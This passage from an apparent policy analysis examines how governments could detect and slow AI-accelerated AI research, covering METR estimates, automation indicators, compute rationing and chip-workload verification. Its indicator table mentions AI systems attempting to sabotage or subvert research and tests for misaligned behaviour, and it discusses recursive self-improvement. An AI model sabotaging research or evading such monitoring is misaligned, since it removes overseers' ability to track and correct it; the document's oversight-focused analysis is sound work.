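| Any extra R&D compute, without AI's help | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 to 1.15 | 1.15 |

On Tadepalli's account, holding R&D compute to its old trend would remove more than a third of the acceleration, so Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. METR's account implies that such a limit would remove little of the acceleration, and that a government would have to influence how the company uses AI in its research. Limits on compute could achieve more if, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, new methods help mainly in large training runs, because restricting those runs would also slow algorithmic progress.

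Attribution already matters under Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than compute or other inputs, is the plausible reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Counting only AI's direct help, 44% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.36, well short of the threshold. Including the extra compute that AI made worthwhile raises the figure to 1.74.

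The source of the extra chips matters too. If Anthropic diverted them from serving customers, the acceleration used chips it already had, and neither export controls nor satellite images would have revealed it. If Anthropic bought or rented more, suppliers and cloud providers could have seen the growth but not its purpose. Better software can also pay for more hardware. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and points out that more revenue means more money for compute. A government that controls the supply of new chips would therefore regain some influence over an acceleration that began in software.

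## How much warning would a software-led acceleration give?

The two large data centres described earlier gave outsiders 19 and 32 months of warning before they could produce a new model. A software-led acceleration needs no construction. Researchers and AI agents do the work inside a company, on chips that are already running, and only employees can use the first models that result. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what it shows to invited evaluators, and what they can infer from the models it releases.

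Outsiders got a firm estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic about a year late. METR's estimate, published on 5 November 2026, was that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. Anthropic had given some earlier hints. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In late September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Even well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

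Unreleased models explain part of the delay. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report and has no plans to release. The risk report covered the period up to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it appeared.

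A released model can also do more inside the company than outside it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that developers can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users can.

### How far automation has come

Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites these figures. News coverage shortened the description. For example, the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) leaves out the supervision.

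The speed-up from automation depends partly on how much of researchers' time the automated work used to take. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of their time and AI now does it unaided. The same people can then get through 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work. At a share of 50% the factor would be 2, and at 90% it would be 10. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast. For both figures to be right, AI would also have to make them about nine times as fast at the remaining 74%. The 26% could also overstate the gain if AI mostly took over easy tasks or did things nobody would otherwise have done.

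Many different curves fit the rise from 1% to 26%, because it has only two data points. If the share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, AI leads half of the work by January 2027 and all of it by about November 2027. If instead the ratio of AI-led work to other work keeps doubling every month, as it did on average between the two dates, AI reaches half around October 2026. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

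OpenAI described its progress by task length instead. According to GovAI, the company reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete R&D tasks that would take its staff days. This statement doesn't give those tasks' share of the work, so nobody can use it to tell whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or behind.

METR's November estimate led many people to expect full automation sooner. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", a scenario of rapidly automated AI research, and extrapolates that perhaps less than a year remains until AI can improve itself without people. Cotra similarly extrapolates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, much sooner than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. Both writers call these extrapolations naive, and both start from METR's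 estimate for a single company, so they share any errors in it.

Sceptics doubt that the gains extend to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and developers have focused their training. METR recently tested models on tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

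These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that full automation is imminent, but weaker reasons to doubt an acceleration, because progress can speed up a lot while people still make the important choices. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility.

### The remaining signs, from earliest to latest

Outsiders can still look for signs of automated research, although they can see several of these only if the company discloses them. The order in the table is approximate.

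| Sign | When it appears | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research skills | Before a company relies on AI for research | Easily: the tests favour checkable tasks and models soon max them out |
| Share of code written by AI | Early in automation | Very easily: code can multiply while research barely speeds up |
| Share of research that AI leads | As automation spreads | Moderately: the company chooses the definition |
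| Compute moving to internal AI agents | As automation spreads | Moderately: agents may be doing safety work, or work of little value |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed | As automation spreads | Easily: people judge their own speed badly |
| Scores of unreleased models | After faster research has produced better models | Less easily, though the choice of analysis matters |
| Scores of released models | Months later, or never | Moderately: they leave out the best models |
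| Defects and security incidents caused by AI | After something has gone wrong | Hardly at all about the harm, but they don't measure speed |

In general, the earlier a sign appears, the more easily it misleads. For example, a warning based on the share of code written by AI would have come long before one based on the pace of research. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. When articles reported seven months later that this had come true at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it had not. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, yet the company still estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold.

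Tests of skill have a different problem, which is that their results can be very imprecise. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A government using 24 hours as its warning threshold could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

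Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Longer tasks are slower to calibrate, because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. Test designers often guess the time instead, which adds to the uncertainty.

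Better tests of skill wouldn't measure how much a company's research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators that companies, governments and independent researchers could start to track. Some concern the extent of automation or the pace of progress, and others concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research that AI does.

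| Indicator | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, before a company hands it over |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| Staged attempts by AI to sabotage research | How often the company's safeguards would catch a real attempt |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision the AI systems need |
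| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use | Which work AI speeds up, and whether safety teams gain as much as others |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences research priorities, training runs and releases |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people have given up, and how much they still check |
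| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Whether more errors get through when people check less |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing staff or widening the gaps between them |
| Division of compute among activities | Whether chips are moving to internal AI workers |
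| Compute's share of research spending | Whether the company is substituting machines for people |
| List of actions that AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over |

The most useful pair of measures for detecting a software-led acceleration is the yearly fall in required compute and the division of compute among activities. The first measures the acceleration itself, and Chan and colleagues expect automated research to show up there as large, sustained gains. The second would reveal a shift of existing chips from serving customers to research.

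Most of the other indicators are ambiguous on their own. Compute's share of spending rises when chips get more expensive, even if AI isn't doing more of the research. A shrinking staff suggests automation, but a fast-growing company can automate heavily and keep hiring. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several indicators together. They would worry, for instance, if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work rose together.

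Independent researchers can estimate headcount and how companies divide their compute from public sources, but they need a company's cooperation for nearly everything else. Companies have reasons to be selective about what they share, since good results help them sell products and recruit staff while bad ones embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They think the best candidates for this reporting are compute use, compute's share of spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI to subvert research.

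Anthropic already publishes some of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would help with the main weakness of the 26% figure, which is that the company defined and measured it itself.

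The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) primer of November 2026 describes research in which AI agents write code, repair infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI took over those two jobs as well, research would be close to what AISI calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human intervention. Records of high-stakes decisions would reveal that change more directly than test scores. AISI warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure capabilities and assess risks, so a government that waits until it needs these records may get them too late.

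### Thresholds meant to sound an alarm

An indicator can give warning only if someone has decided in advance what level calls for action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues offer indicators but don't say when automation becomes excessive. It adds that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, oversight and resources but hasn't proposed levels at which they would trigger limits.

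Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress, an AI-driven doubling. Cotra points out that an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so the threshold could in principle be met before the doubling happens.

The result depends heavily on how the company converts productivity into progress. Redwood Research discusses an earlier estimate by Anthropic that overall progress would double only if AI's boost to staff productivity grew roughly tenfold, from about fourfold at the time to about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought a fivefold boost would be enough. If the pace of progress is a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold boost makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Greenblatt's. The same productivity measurement could therefore put the company well short of its threshold or close to it, depending on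 which estimate it uses.

METR has twice reviewed how Anthropic judged the risks from automated research. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. METR also asked for more early-warning indicators.

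In its review of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk is high. The timing is more troubling, because METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. If progress were twice as fast as before, that gap would contain more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

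A company can also revise its own threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D among the changes since the previous report. An update may well be an improvement, but it means outsiders can't easily compare one report with the next.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a threshold depends on how a company organises its research. For example, it might apply as soon as an AI system is allowed to start training its successor without a person's approval. Inspectors could check that from a list of permissions before any speed-up had occurred. However, the threshold could miss an acceleration like Anthropic's,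 which began while people were still directing the research. A threshold for speed would catch that case, but only after the acceleration had begun.

### What a six-month decision costs

Suppose a government takes six months to agree on a rule and put it into effect. Meanwhile, AI keeps improving:

months of old-pace progress = speed of progress × months of delay

At the old pace, the rule arrives after six months of progress. At twice that pace it arrives after the equivalent of 12 months, and at five times the pace after 30 months. The government also needs time to find out that an acceleration has begun. The table assumes four months for this, close to the gap between 15 July and METR's review.

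| Speed of progress | 6 months to decide | 4 months to find out, 6 to decide | 4 months to find out, 1 to apply a prepared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2× | 12 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 5× | 30 months | 50 months | 25 months |

If effective compute had been growing 12.6-fold a year, then during the six-month decision it would grow about 3.5-fold at the old pace, 12.6-fold at double that pace and about 560-fold at five times that pace. Officials who began drafting rules for one generation of models would end up regulating very different models.

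The calculation assumes a steady pace, which is optimistic if AI's help with research compounds. If progress starts at twice the old pace and accelerates smoothly to four times the old pace over the six months, the period contains about 17 months of old-pace progress instead of 12.

A government can also work backwards from how much AI progress it will accept before a rule applies. If the limit is a year's worth at the old pace, it has 12 months to notice and act if the pace stays the same, six months if it doubles and about ten weeks if it rises fivefold. A yearly report like the one New York's regulator will publish from 2028 is too slow for either of the faster cases.

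Rules agreed in advance save the most time. GovAI's proposals include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which a government could write before anyone reaches it. But a prepared rule may respond to a false alarm, and the earliest signs produce the most false alarms. Matching the response to the quality of the evidence can limit the damage. A jump in test scores or in the share of AI-led research could trigger monthly reporting and an outside check, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Limits on the research itself could wait for the scores of unreleased models, provided inspectors see those scores within weeks.

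## Would rationing research compute slow software progress?

A developer that stops buying chips still needs experiment compute to test its ideas and, once AI systems do the research, inference compute to run those systems. A government trying to slow a software-led acceleration could ration either kind. The effect would depend largely on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, and economists' estimates of that differ widely.

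### What past innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pre-training. Barnett included a method only if the developers had used it, or had been inspired by it, in these models or their predecessors. The analysis had four steps:

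1. Find the paper that introduced the method.
2. Estimate the computation behind every model that the inventors trained for the paper, and add it up.
3. Note the number and type of their chips, which gives the speed of their hardware.
4. Count how many of the methods would still have been possible under a given limit on total operations or on hardware.

The inventors of the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all. They trained each model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

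Eighteen of the 36 methods took no more than 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in under four days. Nine of the 18 took almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could check them without training whole models. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

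Limits on operations and limits on hardware block different methods. ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model's training among many chips, took almost no computation to test, but its inventors needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have stopped it, even though a cap on operations would not have.

The finding is weaker for recent research. None of the eight methods from 2024 fits under 10^21 FLOP. Their papers also don't give enough detail to work out the hardware, so the eight-chip result comes entirely from older work. Among methods that took significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median method in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress.

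A single project of that size would use very little of a frontier company's compute. OpenAI's data centres hold about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could perform 10^24 operations in 25 minutes at 40% utilisation. Companies use so much research compute because they run many projects, including ones that fail. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and early explorations that never reached a published paper. They show whether one successful project fits under a limit, but not how many ideas a company could try in a year.

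Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, which Barnett mentions as an example, a laboratory could repeat all the published work behind the transformer 25 times a month. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, would have used up 13 years of that allowance.

Barnett also counts every method equally, although some matter far more than others. According to the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the progress up to 2023. The transformer gave by far the larger gain and was among the methods in the catalogue that took the least compute to develop, while the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP. Weighting the methods by importance might therefore make caps look even less effective at preventing discoveries. But since the transformer's advantage grows with scale,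 a cap that allowed its discovery could still have kept researchers from learning how valuable it was.

METR (2026) analysed a more recent example of the promise and limits of small experiments, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. But the model has only 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training it probably looks very different from what matters for models with over 100 billion. Under a strict ration, a company might collect many ideas like these but be unable to find out which work in a large model.

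### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Barnett's catalogue describes research by people who had a lot of chips for each researcher. Automated research would reverse that, with a huge number of AI researchers sharing the same chips. Economists describe such a situation with a constant-elasticity production function:

speed of software progress = (w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

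K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's level. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the simple model introduced earlier, K^w × L^(1 − w). When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed, however much labour is added. For example, with today's compute and w and σ both at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double today's speed. The cap is proportional to K, so halving experiment compute would halve it.

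*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The four companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

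Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth in model size. A researcher who wants to test an idea at close to the size of the best current model needs more compute every year, so these "frontier experiments" had become more expensive even though compute had become cheaper. When they replaced raw compute with the number of frontier experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

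Neither estimate is dependable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently in one robustness check, the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89. The estimate near zero has a deeper problem because, for lack of better data, they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Denain and Wu also later found that final training runs take only a small part of a developer's research computing, which fits poorly with the assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

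Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, considers how much each value of σ would limit the speed of AI research. Economists have estimated σ in other industries, including a figure of 0.7 from one study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would cap AI research on the same chips at about six times today's speed. Davidson considers any cap below 10 times implausible. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at about 30 times or higher.

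Davidson gives several reasons why AI research should differ from manufacturing:

- The studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold. Automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
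- A company can choose whichever research methods need the least compute.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms don't make those more plentiful. Davidson replies that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which could have hidden the effects of a moderate shortage of experiments.

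Newer evidence supports the point about smarter researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight research tasks and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. The human baseline was the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 could match this baseline with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

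If the 2.3 is taken at face value, a company that let Opus 5.5 choose its experiments could lose half of its experiment compute and still progress as fast as before. If the trend continued, a government would gain only three months from each further halving. But the tasks give quick feedback and easily checked results. Each attempt also ran one experiment at a time, so the 2.3 measures how much sooner the model finished on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that this isn't the same as needing half as many chips. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months.

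### What a ration would achieve

The table shows how much the elasticity matters. It assumes equal weights (w = 0.5) and a hundred times today's research labour, all of it supplied by AI systems. The second column shows how fast research would go without rationing, and the others show how much of that speed rationing would remove.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed without rationing (today = 1) | Halve experiment compute | Halve the AI workforce's compute | Halve both |
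|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | −5% | −46% | −50% |
| 1 | 10 | −29% | −29% | −50% |
| 0.83 (Davidson's low end) | 6 | −40% | −19% | −50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −50% | −1% | −50% |

If σ is 2, rationing experiments is nearly useless, because the enormous workforce makes up for almost all of the lost compute. If σ is 0.5, halving experiment compute cancels the entire benefit of having a hundred times as much labour. The effect of rationing therefore depends on σ, which researchers haven't managed to measure. The weights matter too, though less. Tadepalli's case for restricting R&D compute assumes σ = 1 and a compute weight of 0.45, which would imply a loss of 27% instead of 29%. METR's two sets of guesses imply 22% and 38%.

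Companies can't learn much about the elasticity from their present experience, because with today's labour, halving experiment compute would slow progress by 27% to 33% in all four rows. The rows differ greatly only when labour is abundant, as it is at a hundred times today's level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute teams get, then compare the teams' progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would make this cheaper. They could also just ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

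A government that can ration both uses of chips doesn't have to wait for the answer. Rationing the AI workforce does a lot where rationing experiments does little, and vice versa. Halving both uses cuts the speed in half in every row, because halving all the inputs in this formula always halves the output. A company also can't get around a joint ration by moving chips between experiments and AI researchers.

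The loss could be smaller than 50% for two reasons. First, large numbers of researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work, so losing half of them would matter less. In METR's forecasting model, where the exponents sum to about 0.9, halving all inputs results in a 46% loss. Second, people may still do part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research labour as physical compute multiplied by efficiency and assumes that research tasks depend on one another. As long as only people can do some important tasks, a smaller AI workforce slows research less than the table suggests.

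### How many AI researchers a cluster can run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Consider a model with 500 billion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token and is trained with 10^26 FLOP on about 32,000 H100s. If each parameter takes one byte, the model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter in use, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At 50 tokens a second each, more than 300,000 copies would have to run continuously for a year to use as much computation as the training run did.

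The number of copies a cluster can run is

copies = chips × useful operations per chip per second / (operations per token × tokens per copy per second)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but a model that is writing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Suppose it uses 10% of the chip's peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, somewhat smaller than one building at Abilene, could then run

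100,000 × 10^14 / (2 × 10^11 × 50) = 1 million copies

A single eight-chip server could run 80 copies. These are rough estimates, since a model with ten times as many parameters in use would reduce both numbers tenfold, and one copy isn't necessarily equivalent to one human researcher. But they show why inference compute offers a different kind of leverage from training compute. Someone who steals or downloads a model can run it on hardware that nobody will notice, but running a million artificial researchers requires a large data centre.

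An inference ration would have to be strict to slow progress, because a thousand H100s could run 10,000 copies of a model around the clock, probably more than the research staff of any AI company. The ration would also weaken as better software let each chip run more copies. OpenAI has described how it gets more output from the same hardware through caching, better load balancing and other software changes. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol made several of these improvements autonomously.

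AI researchers may run short of compute for experiments well before they run short of compute for inference. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent about ten weeks looking for better neural network designs. It submitted roughly 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 chips in constant use. If each of a million copies needed that much, their experiments would take 1.4 million chips. That is fourteen times as many as the copies run on, and most of what OpenAI has. One agent's work can't establish how much the typical AI researcher needs, but it suggests that an elasticity as high as 2 is optimistic unless AI researchers learn to manage with far fewer experiments.

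Companies are already moving chips to AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether internal coding inference now takes up a large or small part of OpenAI's research compute.

### Ways to write the rule

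Barnett describes two kinds of cap that would apply to everyone. A FLOP cap gives each researcher or company a budget of operations, which could renew monthly or after auditors confirm that nobody used it for prohibited work. Officials could enforce it by allocating time on central cloud computers or by using on-chip mechanisms that count operations. A hardware cap limits the chips someone may own and use, for example to five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. It would require a chip registry and a way to verify where the chips are.

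A government that only wanted to slow the leading companies could instead set a much higher cap for each of them, or limit the share of their compute that goes to research. These two rules have very different effects in a growing industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, including final training runs, and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took 60% of the total. Suppose its compute spending then triples in a year, roughly as Epoch AI expects OpenAI's to do in 2026.

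| Rule | R&D compute after one year | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, research stays at 60% | $12.3 billion | – |
| Research may take at most 50% | $10.2 billion | −17% |
| Research may not exceed the 2025 amount | $4.1 billion | −67% |

Under the 50% limit, research compute still grows 2.5-fold, and the company can use more if it attracts more customers. The limit would mainly prevent a sudden shift of chips from customers to research, which export controls can't prevent. A freeze at the 2025 amount is much harsher, and the gap between that amount and what the company could otherwise afford widens every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as dependent on compute. In that model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

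The mildest rule would require companies to report how they divide their compute. This wouldn't slow anyone down, but officials could hardly choose a sensible cap without the information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. Any stronger rule would also need inspectors who can tell research from other work, since a company could report an AI researcher's compute as customer use.

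Rules that cover only the leading companies would leave a large gap, because those companies probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Seven of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue came from universities. If outsiders publish what they find, the rationed companies can use it too. A government could close the gap by extending the caps to universities and small firms, but that would restrict a lot of harmless science.

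### What rationing would cost

Safety researchers need the same chips to train models with known flaws, look for dangerous behaviour and test whether a safeguard still works in a larger model. A cap on all R&D compute would force companies to choose between this work and research on capabilities, and a company under commercial pressure might cut safety first. The government could exempt safety research, but the boundary between the two is unclear. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks are meant to represent frontier AI research in general, but they include aligning models against adversarial prompts, which a company could easily count as safety work.

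Rationing also delays the benefits of AI along with the risks, a tradeoff Barnett thinks is probably worthwhile. And a country that rations compute loses part of its lead if its rivals don't ration too.

A less obvious drawback of rationing is that researchers would adapt to it. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that take less compute to develop. Chinese companies provide some evidence, because they already work with far fewer chips. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, including multi-head latent attention, though developers tend to cite their own work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. The two Chinese companies still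 use most of their research compute for work outside final training runs, so scarcity hasn't stopped them from experimenting.

Methods suited to scarce compute also help people with few chips train capable models. If rationing pushed research toward such methods, compute thresholds could lose their effect faster. If required compute falls tenfold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a single server after three years, as calculated earlier. If scarcity led researchers to methods that cut the requirement twentyfold a year, it would take 2.3 years. Barnett hopes that caps would instead slow algorithmic progress overall, giving governments more time before dangerous models can be trained below the limit. If caps slowed the yearly fall to fivefold, it would take 4.3 years.

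## Can monitoring show what research is running on a chip?

Rationing research compute works only if inspectors can tell research from other work. This requires workload verification, which means checking what kind of computation a set of chips is performing. An inspector might ask where a chip is, whether it is training or running a model, which model it is running, and whether the work is AI research. These questions get harder in that order, and a government trying to track software-led acceleration mostly needs to answer the last one.

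*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work on known or hidden chips. The tools are security features inside chips, network taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical effects such as power draw. Many of these had yet to be built or properly tested in 2025. The readiness column below combines Ansari's ratings from April 2026 with tests published since.

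| Check | What it observes | What it can prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | How fast a chip answers a coded message | The chip is within a certain distance of a known place | Near-term |
| Workload classifier | Power draw, memory use, data traffic | The chip is probably training a model, or probably not | Usable with cooperative operators; early tests against disguise |
| Comparison with declared work | Power draw | The chip is doing something its operator didn't declare | One laboratory test |
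| Limit on links between chips | Nothing; it restricts data traffic | Large training runs outside approved groups are impractical | Speculative |
| Logs with partial re-computation | Fingerprints of saved weights and outputs | Declared work happened as described | Research stage for training, further along for running models |
| Approved-model list | The identity of each model a chip loads | Only listed models run | Research stage |
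| Review of code, prompts and outputs | The content of the work | The work does or doesn't look like AI research | Tools exist, but outsiders can't yet confirm that they cover everything |

### Where is the chip?

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key it stores and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The real limit is tighter, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down the region where the chip could be.

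Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Versions that resist physical tampering need more research.

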